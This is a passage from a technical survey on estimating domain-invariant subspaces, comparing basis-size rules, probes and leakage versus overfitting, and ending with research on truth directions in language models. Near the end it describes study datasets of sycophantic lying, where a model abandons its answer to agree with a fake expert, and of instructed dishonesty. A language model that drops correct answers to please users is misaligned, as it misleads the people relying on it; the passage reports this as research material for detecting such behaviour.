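Both methods removed most of the stereotype effect. SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE, but left it larger than the original in one model and smaller in the other. Although SPLINCE preserved the covariance with the label exactly, it changed the models' use of that covariance.

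## Why does too large an invariant basis absorb domain-specific information?

If the invariant subspace has dimension m and the estimated basis has r > m columns, the basis must include domain-specific directions, whatever method produced it, and projecting onto it keeps domain-specific information. Whether this does harm depends on which of these directions it includes. Experiments on basis size are hard to interpret because overfitting can produce the same pattern.

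### Counting the spare columns

Let B be an orthonormal basis with r columns, and let B_inv and B_spe be the bases of the two true, orthogonal subspaces, as before. Each column b of B has length 1, so

‖B_inv^T b‖² + ‖B_spe^T b‖² = 1.

Adding this up over all the columns gives

‖B_inv^T B‖² + ‖B_spe^T B‖² = r,

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles between the basis and the invariant subspace. There are at most m of these cosines and none is above 1, so the term is at most m. The second term, which is the same sum for the domain-specific subspace, must therefore be at least r − m.

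For example, let m = 1, let coordinate 1 be the invariant direction, and take the two columns (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0). Their squared cosines with the domain-specific plane are 0.36 and 0.64, which add up to 1, the minimum for r = 2. Neither column is purely domain-specific, but 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second is (0, 1, 0), which is coordinate 2. In general, the span of B contains at least r − m dimensions that lie entirely in the domain-specific subspace. This version of the result doesn't need the two true subspaces to be at right angles.

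The proof uses no data and no loss function. Training can change m by changing the features, but the inequality holds for any features the network learns. If the columns of B are not independent, the inequality holds with the dimension of their span in place of r. This matters for DARSD, whose loss does not keep the columns orthonormal, so some of its extra columns could repeat others.

The same count appears in *StablePCA* (2025), which compares estimated projectors with a true shared subspace of dimension 3. A rank-k estimate has a squared distance of at least k − 3 from the true projector, even if it contains the whole shared subspace. For ranks 5 and 10, *StablePCA* therefore reports a "subspace capture error", the fraction of the shared subspace that the estimate misses. This is a sensible measure of lost information, but it does not measure leakage, so a basis that keeps all d directions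 has a capture error of zero.

### When the extra directions do harm

The inequality counts the domain-specific directions in the basis but does not measure how much they harm predictions. A domain-specific direction affects predictions only if the features vary along it and the classifier gives it some weight. If the basis in the three-coordinate example consists of coordinates 1 and 3, a linear discriminant fitted to unlimited data gives the noise in coordinate 3 a weight of zero and is still 84.1% accurate in the new domain.

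With limited data, the weight on a noise direction will not be exactly zero. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, analyse this problem for regression when the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed and only the distribution of the inputs changes. For ordinary least squares with n examples and noise variance σ², each uncorrelated direction adds an error of the order of

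(σ²/n) × (target variance along the direction / source variance along it).

With 1,000 examples, 50 useless directions add about 5% of σ² if their variances stay the same. If their variances are 100 times larger in the target, the directions add about 5σ². They are harmful in that case even though none ever had a misleading relation to the outcome.

Tang and colleagues prove a similar result for ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In their data, a few high-variance directions carry the signal, and many other directions have low variance. Keeping the low-variance directions can be harmless if the source has enough of them and their overall variance is no larger in the target. But they also construct a case in which the target varies strongly along those directions. With n training examples, the error of ridge regression then falls no faster than 1/√n, whatever the penalty, while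 regression on the leading principal components alone achieves 1/n.

A learned linear map can also avoid harm by shrinking the columns it doesn't need. In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) trained a map from the 3,072 hidden dimensions of a vision-language model to 128 dimensions, using classification tasks from ten image datasets. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, suppressed directions that did not help distinguish the classes. At the best layer, the map had an effective dimension of about 10. Removing its 15 strongest directions from the model lowered accuracy by 12.9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for removing 128 random directions. An orthonormal basis cannot shrink its spare columns because each column must have length 1.

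### Which directions fill the spare columns?

Why too large a basis absorbs domain-specific information depends on the method's objective. Suppose the basis in the three-coordinate example already contains coordinate 1 and has room for one more column. The table compares the two candidates for that column, using a linear discriminant on both basis columns to measure accuracy.

| Second column | Average variance in A and B | Average accuracy in A and B | Accuracy in the new domain |
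| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate 2 | 3.5 | 95.3% | 18.5% |
| Coordinate 3 | 5 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

A method that maximises variance would add coordinate 3, which is harmless here, but one that maximises source accuracy would add coordinate 2 and seriously harm performance in the new domain.

Variance is not a safe criterion either. Choosing both columns by variance gives coordinate 3 and a blend of coordinates 1 and 2 in the ratio 1 to 1.6. This basis no longer contains the invariant direction, and a discriminant trained on these two columns is only about 12% accurate in the new domain.

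Penalising disagreement between domains changes which direction fills the spare column, but some direction must fill it. In the four-dimensional example by Seiter and colleagues, Anchor PCA returns three directions although only two are invariant. The third comes from the plane in which each domain has its own strong direction. The table shows how much each domain varies along this third direction.

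| Variance along the third direction | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor PCA, λ = 25 | 37 | 75 | 267 |
| Anchor PCA, λ = ∞ | 106 | 90 | 138 |

With λ = 25, the high variance in domain 3 pulls the third direction towards that domain's strongest one. With λ = ∞, the method picks domain 2's strong direction, which fits all three domains best on average because it lies between the other two, but that direction is still not one of the top three in domains 1 and 3.

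DARSD's training loss combines two of these pressures. Its adversarial loss favors high-variance directions, and its supervised loss favors any direction that predicts the source labels. Neither loss rewards leaving a spare column unused.

### Directions that must be shared

An invariant subspace can also be too large because the definition of invariance is too easy to meet. The leading k-dimensional subspaces of E domains always share at least d − E(d − k) of the d dimensions, when that number is positive. Each domain leaves out d − k dimensions, so the left-out parts of all the domains together span at most E(d − k) dimensions. Any direction orthogonal to all of them lies in every leading subspace.

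With d = 10 and k = 8, the minimum number of shared dimensions is:

| Domains | Dimensions that must be shared |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 or more | 0 |

Two domains therefore share at least six "invariant" directions even if their leading subspaces are random. A third domain can rule out two of them, so the agreement between the first two domains was not evidence that these directions would stay invariant.

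In the four-dimensional example, three domains with k = 3 must share at least one direction. They share two, so only one is evidence of agreement beyond the minimum. Seiter and colleagues account for this in their procedure for testing the dimension of the invariant subspace, which never goes below the minimum. Their gas-sensor experiments are not affected, because keeping 20 or 30 of 128 dimensions in at least three batches does not force any overlap.

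Large values of k make the invariant basis too large even when the minimum is zero. The eigenvalues of the average projector sum to k, so their average is k/d. If k is 95% of d, the average eigenvalue is 0.95 regardless of the data, so a rule that accepts eigenvalues close to 1 will accept many directions.

A basis that is exactly the right size for the source domains may be too large once we include the target, because adding a domain can shrink the invariant subspace but never enlarge it. This is more likely when there are too few source domains, as in the earlier examples with class means.

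### What happened when DARSD's basis grew

Cai and colleagues varied the number of basis columns in DARSD on two transfers, WISDM 12 → 19 and HHAR 8 → 6. DARSD performed best with 24 columns for 128 features. They explain that a smaller basis cannot capture enough invariant patterns, while a larger one is harder to train and more likely to absorb domain-specific information. They recommend a basis size of about 0.2d, where d is the number of features.

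The counting argument makes leakage a plausible explanation for the decline, but the experiment doesn't show that leakage caused it, because Cai and colleagues did not measure how much domain information the basis contained at each size. The true m is also unknown. If it were 10, the best-performing basis would already contain at least 14 domain-specific dimensions, provided its columns were independent.

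Overfitting is an alternative explanation, since a larger basis gives the network more ways to fit chance patterns in a small training set. WISDM has about 45 training recordings per person on average, compared with about 1,400 in HHAR. If overfitting determined the best size, we would expect HHAR to support a larger basis, but 24 columns worked best on both transfers. This is weak evidence against overfitting, because there are only two transfers and the datasets differ in other ways.

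Another explanation is that adding columns makes the softmax spread its weights more evenly unless the coordinates also grow, which can make the rebuilt features more alike. If all the other coordinates are equal, a column receives half the total weight only when its coordinate exceeds theirs by the logarithm of the number of other columns, which is 3.1 with 24 columns and 4.8 with 128. This effect doesn't depend on the amount of training data or on any leakage.

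*PreSO* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a different setting, training a language model on its own outputs. The method corrects the model using the leading directions of a measured shift in its representations. Keeping 128 directions worked better than keeping 512, 1,024 or all of them. But keeping more directions also made the correction larger, so the paper says the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dimension from that of size. The comparison also doesn't show that the added directions were themselves harmful.

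Cai and colleagues report a related pattern for the weight on the adversarial loss. Performance was stable for weights from 0.25 to 0.50 and declined outside that range. They attribute the decline at low weights to invariant information being lost when the features are reconstructed. They attribute the decline at high weights to domain-specific information entering the basis, which fits what the loss rewards.

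But a high weight could hurt even if the basis took in nothing new, by pushing the network towards the collapse described earlier, in which all the features become identical. Again, only a direct measurement of domain information would distinguish the two explanations.

### A similar decline without a change of domain

Performance can rise and then fall with basis size even when the training and test data come from the same dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent whether an answer is correct. They took the internal activations of 11 models on correct and incorrect answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They reduced the activations to between 1 and 32 dimensions using partial least squares, which finds directions that vary together with the labels. They then trained a probe on the reduced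 activations and tested it on unseen questions.

Every model did best with between 2 and 8 dimensions. The table shows the AUROC for four of the models. The last column is for a probe trained on all the dimensions, with a penalty on large weights.

| | 1 dimension | Best size | 32 dimensions | All dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 (3 dimensions) | 0.621 | 0.80 |
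| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.861 (3 dimensions) | 0.751 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.902 (5 dimensions) | 0.849 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 (2 dimensions) | 0.939 | 0.95 |

Cho and colleagues attribute this decline to overfitting, in which the extra directions fit noise in the training data. As evidence, they note that results also varied more between test folds as the dimension grew. For GPT-2, the standard deviation rose from 0.003 with one dimension to 0.034 with 32. Leakage between domains cannot explain the decline, because the dataset did not change.

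Partial least squares is likely to overfit as it adds directions. The first direction follows the difference between the average correct and average incorrect activation. Later directions improve the fit to the training labels, and with enough of them the method reproduces ordinary least squares on all the features. GPT-2 has 768 features and the training data contain at most about 1,300 answers, so such a regression can easily fit noise.

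The last column also shows that the penalised probe on all dimensions did better than the best small subspace in nine of the 11 models, so the added directions are not harmful in themselves. For GPT-2, the probe reached 0.80, compared with 0.621 for the 32-dimensional subspace.

The decline was much smaller when Cho and colleagues chose the subspace with distributed alignment search, which looks for directions whose values can be swapped between a correct and an incorrect answer to flip the prediction. GPT-2's score fell from 0.762 at 5 dimensions to 0.735 at 32. The best size also varied by dataset. In a separate test of Qwen2-7B, it was 12 dimensions on TruthfulQA, 5 on FEVER, 3 on SciQ and 2 on CommonsenseQA. The peak of such a curve is therefore a poor estimate of a subspace's true dimension.

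A different comparison in the same paper does suggest that large bases contain dataset-specific information. Cho and colleagues trained probes for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets.

| Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | FEVER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 3,584 dimensions | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 5 dimensions | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

Within TruthfulQA, the probe on all dimensions had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the probe on five. So the extra dimensions helped on new questions from the same dataset but hurt on other datasets. Overfitting to individual training examples would normally hurt performance on both.

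We would expect this from leakage, but the evidence comes from only one model and two basis sizes. The five-dimensional results also differ by up to 0.07 between two of the paper's tables, which matters when the gaps are only 0.10 to 0.14.

### Separating leakage from overfitting

We can tell the two apart by extending the three-coordinate example. We start with coordinate 1 and add either 50 coordinates of pure noise or coordinate 2. The classifier is a linear discriminant with known variances and estimated means. Its approximate accuracies are as follows.

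| Features | Training examples | New data from A and B | New domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate 1 | unlimited | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Coordinate 1 and 50 noise coordinates | 50 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Coordinate 1 and 50 noise coordinates | 500 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| The same, with five times the noise in the new domain | 500 | 83.0% | 70.4% |
| Coordinates 1 and 2 | unlimited | 95.3% | 18.5% |

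In the second and third rows, the noise coordinates have the same distribution in every domain, with a standard deviation of 1, so they are invariant and there is no leakage. Accuracy still falls, equally in the source and new domains, but it recovers with more training data. With coordinate 2, accuracy rises on new source data but collapses in the new domain, and more data from A and B would not help.

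In the fourth row, overfitting and a domain-specific change in variance together lower accuracy in the new domain, so comparing source and target accuracy is not enough to separate the two causes. The classifier has small accidental weights on the noise coordinates, and the larger noise in the new domain magnifies their effect. With 50,000 training examples instead of 500, accuracy in the new domain would rise to 83.8%.

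An experiment on DARSD could use the same logic. It would train the method with, say, 8, 16, 24, 48 and 96 columns, on several different amounts of source data, and take three measurements at each size:

- accuracy on held-out recordings from the source person
- accuracy on the target person
- how well a new probe can tell the two people apart from the projected features, among recordings of the same activity.

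If overfitting is the cause, source and target accuracy should both fall as the basis grows, and the best basis size should increase with the amount of data. If leakage is the cause, source accuracy should stay high while the probe gets better at identifying the person, and more source data should not close the gap between source and target accuracy. The probe needs its own held-out data, because a probe with more inputs can overfit too.

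A successful probe would show that domain information is present, but not that the classifier uses it. To test this, we could add an artificial sensor signal along a known direction before projecting the features. The signal would accompany certain activities in the training data and different ones in the target data. If larger bases let the signal through, we could subtract it from the target features and see whether accuracy recovers. We would also need to repeat the experiment without the softmax, because its behavior changes with the number of columns.

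### When the basis is too small

If r is instead smaller than m, the basis misses at least m − r dimensions of the invariant subspace. Domain-specific information can still leak in, because even a single column can be tilted towards a spurious feature, as with (0.8, 0.6, 0).

A basis can miss some invariant dimensions without losing accuracy. Suppose two invariant coordinates each equal the label y plus independent unit noise. Using one coordinate gives 84.1% accuracy, and using both gives 92.1%. A single basis column along their sum also gives 92.1%, because the sum contains everything the two coordinates reveal about the label. More generally, if K classes differ only in their means, a linear classifier needs at most K − 1 directions, which would be five for the six activities in WISDM and HHAR.

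This makes it less obvious why DARSD did worse with fewer than 24 columns. Activities may differ in more than their means, and a larger basis may be easier to train. The result shows that DARSD needed about 24 columns to work well, but it doesn't show that the invariant subspace has 24 dimensions.

In the experiments on language models, AUROC usually fell less when the basis was too small than when it was too large. GPT-2 lost 0.040 when the basis had one dimension instead of three, and 0.137 when it had 32. But this depends on the model. Qwen2.5-14B lost 0.024 with one dimension and 0.012 with 32.

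Some methods perform better with a much larger shared subspace than DARSD's. *VCR* (2026), a method for wearable-sensor data with missing signals, splits features into a part shared across sensor types and a part specific to each type. During training, it learns which basis vectors to switch on, starting from a chosen fraction of the feature dimension. The table shows its F1 scores on three datasets.

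| Starting size of the shared subspace | WESAD | AAUWSS | DaLiA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of dimensions | 0.594 | 0.251 | 0.668 |
| 75% of dimensions | 0.644 | 0.282 | 0.671 |
| 90% of dimensions | 0.640 | 0.287 | 0.752 |

Starting the shared part at 50% of the dimensions gave the lowest score on all three datasets. When it started at 75% or 90%, it settled at more than 80%. These results concern what sensors have in common, not what stays the same across people or devices, so they do not contradict DARSD's results, which favor about 20%. But they show that a fraction that works for one kind of split may be far too small for another.

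## How are the basis size chosen and the invariance checked?

Plotting accuracy against basis size is a poor way to estimate m, the dimension of the invariant subspace, because overfitting and leakage of domain-specific information can both lower accuracy. Several methods instead estimate m from the source domains. These methods make different assumptions. Some tend to underestimate m, which loses signal, and others tend to overestimate it, which makes leakage unavoidable.

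### Reading the size from the eigenvalues

The simplest rule is to sort the eigenvalues of the average projector, find the largest gap and keep the directions above it. Anchor PCA instead keeps every direction whose eigenvalue is within a tolerance of the largest. Seiter and colleagues set this tolerance to the smaller of 0.05 and 0.5n^(−0.4), where n is the number of samples in the smallest domain. With 5,000 samples, the tolerance is about 0.017.

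Suppose we estimate the average projector in the four-dimensional example from a small sample. The true eigenvalues are 1, 1, 0.61 and 0.39, and the estimates are 1, 0.93, 0.63 and 0.44.

- The gaps are 0.07, 0.30 and 0.19. The largest comes after the second eigenvalue, so the gap rule returns two directions, which is correct.
- The second eigenvalue is 0.07 below the first, which is more than 0.05, so the tolerance rule returns only one direction. Three subspaces of this size must share at least one direction anyway, so the rule has found no real agreement.

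The gap rule fails when most domains share a direction but a few do not. Suppose ten domains give eigenvalues of 0.99, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.13, where the third is 0.90 because one domain lacks that direction. The largest gap comes after the third eigenvalue, so the gap rule returns three directions, while the tolerance rule correctly returns two.

Anchor PCA measures the tolerance from the largest eigenvalue because noise pushes even that eigenvalue below 1, unless the domains' subspaces are so large that they must share a direction. The tolerance has to shrink as the sample size n grows, or it would always admit a domain-specific direction whose true eigenvalue is 0.96. But it has to shrink more slowly than the estimation error, which falls roughly as 1/√n, or noise would keep pushing some invariant directions outside the tolerance. Seiter and colleagues prove that the rule finds the right subspace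 in the limit if the tolerance is proportional to n^(−α), with α between 0 and ½. The proof also assumes that an invariant subspace exists and that each domain has a clear gap in variance between its kth and (k + 1)th directions.

### How often the tolerance rule is right

Seiter and colleagues tested the rule on simulated data from five domains with ten features each. Each domain's leading subspace had five dimensions, of which two were shared by all the domains and three differed from domain to domain. The shared directions had about as much variance as the domain-specific ones in the easy setting, and about half as much in the hard setting. The table shows how often the rule found the correct dimension.

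| Samples per domain | Easy | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | about 64% | about 24% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 5,000 samples, the estimated subspace was typically about 1° from the true one in the easy setting and 2° in the hard one. With 50 samples, most errors were probably like the one in the small example, where noise separates two directions that belong together. The largest domain-specific eigenvalue was typically 0.28 below 1, so it would rarely have fallen within a tolerance of 0.05 without a lot of noise.

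A harder test had only two domains, with eight features and five-dimensional leading subspaces. The largest domain-specific eigenvalue was typically only 0.01 below 1, and sometimes less than 0.001 below. Even with 100,000 samples per domain, the rule was right in only about 68% of easy cases and 57% of hard ones. The tolerance at that sample size is 0.005, so the rule counts some domain-specific directions as invariant. Adding a third domain would probably help more than adding samples from the same two.

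For real data we don't know the correct dimension, but we can check whether the estimate is stable. On the gas-sensor recordings, with k = 30, the estimate fell from nine dimensions to six as the number of source batches rose from three to eight. With k = 10, it fell from three to two. We would expect it to fall, since adding a domain can shrink the invariant subspace but cannot enlarge it. With k = 30, however, the estimate had not clearly levelled off by the eighth batch.

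### Testing one dimension after another

Seiter and colleagues also propose a statistical test, called FindS, for the dimension of the invariant subspace. It uses a statistic that James Schott published in 1999 for a related problem. They test the dimension rather than whether each eigenvalue equals 1 because 1 is the largest value that an eigenvalue or its estimate can take, so the usual confidence intervals do not work.

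A direction lies in every domain's leading subspace exactly when it is at right angles to all the directions that the domains leave out. If these left-out directions together span r dimensions, then m = d − r.

In the four-dimensional example, each domain leaves out one direction. FindS proceeds as follows:

1. It first supposes that m = 3. All three domains would then leave out the same direction. In fact these directions are 50° apart, so with enough data the test rejects this value.
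2. It then supposes that m = 2. The left-out directions would then lie in one plane, which they do, so the test usually does not reject this value and FindS returns 2.

At each step, Schott's statistic measures how far the left-out directions depart from the hypothesized pattern, relative to what sampling noise would produce. The theory assumes Gaussian data, but FindS did about as well on simulated non-Gaussian data.

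With a 5% significance level, FindS chooses the correct dimension about 95% of the time in large samples, and more data does not raise that rate. With too little data, the test often fails to reject a dimension that is too high, so FindS stops early and returns too large a basis. This happened in the hard version of the two-domain simulation, where the median estimate was 3 and the true dimension was 2. In the easy version with 100,000 samples, FindS was right about 96% of the time, compared with 68% for the tolerance rule.

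### AJIVE's limits on the angles

AJIVE chooses the number of shared directions by comparing principal angles with two limits. Feng and colleagues first define them for two data sets:

- The random-direction limit comes from simulating random subspaces of the same dimensions and recording the smallest angle between them. The limit is the 5th percentile of these angles. A larger angle could easily arise by chance.
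- The noise limit comes from a theorem by Wedin. The sine of the angle by which noise tilts an estimated subspace is at most the strength of the noise divided by the smallest singular value of the estimated signal. Feng and colleagues estimate the noise strength by projecting the data onto 1,000 random sets of directions outside the estimated signal. Two noisy copies of one subspace can differ by at most the sum of their tilts, and the limit is the 95th percentile of the estimates of this sum.

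AJIVE counts the angles that are below both limits. With more than two domains, the noise limit becomes a threshold that eigenvalues of the average projector must meet, equal to 1 minus the average squared sine of the domains' tilts.

If noise could tilt each domain's subspace by 20° in the small example, this minimum would be 0.88, and the eigenvalues 1 and 0.93 would both pass. But both would fail the random-direction limit, because three random subspaces of this size always share a direction and so always produce an eigenvalue of 1. AJIVE would therefore return nothing, which is a sign that k = 3 is too large for four features and three domains.

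The noise limit depends on how many directions we initially keep from each data set. In Feng and colleagues' simulation with one shared pattern, the data sets' own patterns were 45° apart, and the correct numbers of directions to keep were 2 and 3.

| Starting sizes | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | no shared direction |
| 2 and 3 | one shared direction |
| 3 and 3 | the 45° pair may also count as shared |
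| 2 and 4 | the noise limit is above the random-direction limit, so it is no help |

Feng and colleagues recommend trying several starting sizes. The noise limit can be much too loose when a data set has many more features than samples, and it then admits directions that are not shared. With 10,000 features and 100 samples, the limit exceeded the true tilt in all 10,000 simulations at every level tested, even the lowest, which should have exceeded it in only half of them.

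### Counting stationary directions

In stationary subspace analysis, the number to choose is instead how many directions have constant means and variances. The original method tests one dimension after another and assumes normally distributed data. *Stationary subspace analysis of nonstationary covariance processes* (Sundararajan, Pipiras and Pourahmadi, 2019) derives a test for series whose mean is always zero but whose covariance changes smoothly.

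They subtract the average covariance from the covariance at a given time, and count the eigenvalues of the difference that are zero, positive and negative. The largest subspace on which the two covariances agree has dimension

(number of zeros) + (number of positives or number of negatives, whichever is smaller).

Each pair of one positive and one negative eigenvalue adds a dimension because the two directions can be mixed so that the rise in variance along one exactly offsets the fall along the other. In the three-coordinate example, subtracting the average of A and B from A gives eigenvalues of 4, 1.65 and −0.15. The formula correctly gives a dimension of 1, but it doesn't identify coordinate 1, because the false solution (3, −2, 0) satisfies the same condition.

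Sundararajan and colleagues estimate how many eigenvalues are zero by first supposing that all of them are, then lowering the number until that many of the smallest eigenvalues are consistent with noise. They prove that the resulting dimension is correct in the limit if the significance level shrinks slowly enough.

The count is meaningful only if the same subspace is stationary at all times. With 128 features, the variance at each time could be above average along 64 directions and below average along the other 64. The formula would then give 64 every time, even if no direction were stationary throughout. Sundararajan and colleagues assume that a common subspace exists and describe testing this assumption as an open problem.

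### Choosing the size by performance

To choose the basis size by leave-one-domain-out validation, we hold out each source domain in turn, fit the basis and classifier on the others, and measure accuracy on the held-out domain. We then pick the size with the highest average accuracy. This needs no model of the noise, but it assumes that the target will differ from the sources roughly as the sources differ from one another.

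The three-coordinate example shows what happens when that assumption fails. The table compares linear discriminants on one and two coordinates.

| Source domains | Held-out accuracy, coordinate 1 | Held-out accuracy, coordinates 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 84.1% | 94.7% |
| A, B and the new domain | 84.1% | 59.3% |

When A and B are the only source domains, validation picks both coordinates, and the classifier is then 18.5% accurate in the new domain. If the new domain is also a source, validation correctly picks coordinate 1 alone.

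Explained variance never falls when we add a direction to a basis, so we can't use it alone to choose the size without always ending up with the largest. If labels are available, Seiter and colleagues suggest the smallest k whose score is within one standard error of the best. They used leave-one-domain-out validation to choose Anchor PCA's penalty λ in 18 tests on the gas-sensor data. Anchor PCA explained more target variance than pooled PCA in 14 tests, the same in two and less in two. Always setting λ to infinity beat pooled PCA in 16, so validation with only three to eight source domains gave no advantage here by that measure.

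DARSD's rule, r = 0.2d, requires no calculation, but its only support is the test on two transfers described earlier. It assumes that m is proportional to the width of the network layer. Widening the layer from 128 to 256 features by copying each one would add no information, yet the recommended size would rise from 26 to 51. On the gas-sensor data, which also have 128 features, Anchor PCA estimated between two and nine invariant dimensions. This is a reason not to use the rule elsewhere, but it doesn't refute the rule for DARSD, because the two methods define invariance differently.

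### Can a probe still identify the domain?

Once we have a basis, we can check invariance by training a probe to predict the domain from the projected features. However, the probe can succeed when there is no leakage, and it can fail when the features are not invariant. The next table gives the best possible accuracy for probes that distinguish two domains, with equal numbers of examples from each. The last column is for probes that see only one class at a time.

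| | All examples | Within a class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate 1, A and B | 50% | 50% |
| Coordinate 1, A and B, with y = +1 in 50% and 90% of cases | 64% | 50% |
| Coordinate 2, A and the new domain | 50% | 98% |

In the second row, the overall probe gives a false positive. Coordinate 1 helps to predict the domain only because it predicts the label, and the label is more often +1 in B. Similarly, if one person climbs stairs much more than another, any feature that indicates stair climbing also helps to identify the person. Removing all such features would remove information the classifier needs.

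In the third row, the overall probe misses a feature whose relation to the label reverses. The probe within each class gets both cases right, but it requires labels in both domains. If the target is unlabelled, we can only run it on the source domains or wait for target labels.

A failed probe also rules out only the kind of pattern it can detect. Coordinate 3 has the same mean in A and B, so a linear probe cannot use it to tell the domains apart. But a probe that uses the coordinate's distance from zero is right 74% of the time, because the coordinate varies more in A. As we saw with LEACE, small neural networks can recover an attribute that linear classifiers can barely detect, so it is worth trying both linear and nonlinear probes.

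A t-SNE plot is weaker evidence than a probe. t-SNE arranges feature vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Overlap between the source and target points suggests at most that the two domains have similar overall distributions. Coordinate 2 has the same distribution in A and the new domain, even though its relation to the class is reversed. Colouring the points by class would reveal the reversal, but this again requires target labels. A two-dimensional plot can also hide a direction that a classifier would use, and it changes with the settings and the random starting positions.

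### What counts as a high probe score?

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that some simple information achieves without the model's features. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The share of the available range that the probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested this on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. The transformers had to infer how much the studies really differed, and Garg used a probe to predict the studies' total precision from the hidden features. The scores are the share of variance in total precision that the probe explained before and after a distribution shift.

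| | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the shift | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 78% |
| After the shift | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 82% |

The drop from 0.64 to 0.40 in the new domain doesn't show that the features stopped working, because the ceiling fell even further. The new data contained less information about the answer. Similarly, a noisier sensor in a phone could lower a probe's accuracy even if the features still captured all the relevant information in the readings.

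A high score can be just as misleading. Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models, using simple classifiers whose input is the text, or the list of moves for the board game Othello, instead of the model's features.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Published probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user's age, gender, education or economic status | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Which discs are black or white on an Othello board (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 |
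| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |

The user probes score very high, but the text of the conversations alone predicts almost as well, so the probes can't settle whether the model has the information. The truth probe has a similar score but is much better evidence, because wording learned from number comparisons is useless for judging translations. When the test statements were also number comparisons, the text alone scored 0.97 to 0.99. Garg could not estimate a ceiling for the first and third of these tasks, so the shares recovered for those two are only approximate.

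We can use the same calculation for a probe that predicts the domain, with the label as the simple information. If y is +1 in 50% of cases in A and 90% in B, the label alone predicts the domain with 70% accuracy. Suppose a probe is 95% accurate on the full features and 75% accurate after projection. The projection has then kept 56% of the domain information measured from chance, but only 20% measured from the 70% floor. A score below the floor would not rule out leakage, because features usually reveal the label imperfectly and could also carry some domain information. The probe within each class avoids this problem.

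### Transfer, discarded features and random bases

We can check more directly whether the projected features keep their relation to the label by training a label probe on one domain and testing it on another. This detects only changes between the domains we test. In the three-coordinate example, a probe trained on coordinate 2 in domain A is 84.1% accurate in domain B, the same as a probe on coordinate 1. In the new domain, the coordinate 2 probe is 2.3% accurate.

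Comparing predicted probabilities can reveal a loss of invariance earlier than comparing accuracy. When coordinate 2 equals 1, the probe trained in A gives a 98% probability that y is +1, but the correct probability in B is 88%. For coordinate 1, the probabilities are the same in both domains.

We should also run the same probes on the discarded part, (I − P)f. If they predict the label equally well in every domain, the basis may have missed something invariant. That information could still be redundant with the kept part, so we should check whether adding it improves accuracy. If the probes predict the domain no better from the discarded part than from the kept part, the split has probably not separated much.

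Comparing the estimated basis with a random basis of the same size shows how much of the result comes from reducing the number of dimensions. Keeping any 24 of 128 dimensions will usually make the domain harder to identify. The estimated basis should therefore make the domain harder to identify than a random one does, while predicting the label at least as well. For DARSD, the random basis would need to go through the same softmax and training. A better result with the estimated basis would show that the choice of directions matters, but not that they are invariant.

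To check whether the basis depends on the choice of source domains, we can estimate it from two separate sets of domains and measure the principal angles between the resulting subspaces. The squared cosines of these angles sum to 24 if two 24-dimensional subspaces are identical. For random ones in 128 dimensions, the sum averages 4.5, which serves as the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues run a similar check on time series, repeating their dimension test on halves and quarters of the recording. If the two subspaces differ, that is a clear warning that the basis depends on the domains, unless the samples are too small for a reliable estimate. Agreement is less conclusive, because both sets of domains may share the same sensor fault.

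### Keeping one domain out of every choice

The final test should use a domain that we did not use to choose the basis size, the penalty, the network or when to stop training. Otherwise the score partly reflects how well we tuned the method to that domain. Even if it contains many recordings, a single test domain is only one example of a new setting, and the next domain may differ in another way.

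Explaining much of a new domain's variance also doesn't show that a method found the invariant subspace. Seiter and colleagues simulated a sixth domain that shared the same two invariant directions as five source domains. In the hard setting, pooled PCA's five directions explained 49.4% of the sixth domain's variance, and Anchor PCA's explained 49.3%. But the largest principal angle between the true invariant plane and the plane of each method's first two directions averaged almost 90° for pooled PCA and about 8° for Anchor PCA.

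## Do language models hold domain-general and domain-specific directions?

Truthfulness in language models is a good case for checking whether directions split into general and specific ones, because researchers have tested it in many domains. A domain here is a kind of statement or situation, such as facts about cities or answers that flatter the user. A linear probe can often classify statements as true or false from a model's internal activations, and the probe's weight vector is called a truth direction.

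Some studies have found truth directions that transfer widely, and others have found directions that fail on closely related data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that these findings are compatible, because a model can hold some directions that work in every domain, others that work in some domains, and others that work in only one.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

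Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Peter Pan can fly") and ethical. They added two new datasets of lying:

- Sycophantic lying: the model answers a science exam question, then sees it again with a fake biography of an expert who prefers a particular answer. If the model drops its first answer to agree with the expert, that counts as a lie. In the matching honest case, the expert prefers the answer the model gave at first.
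- Expectation-inverted lying: the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so Ying and colleagues label it as the lie.

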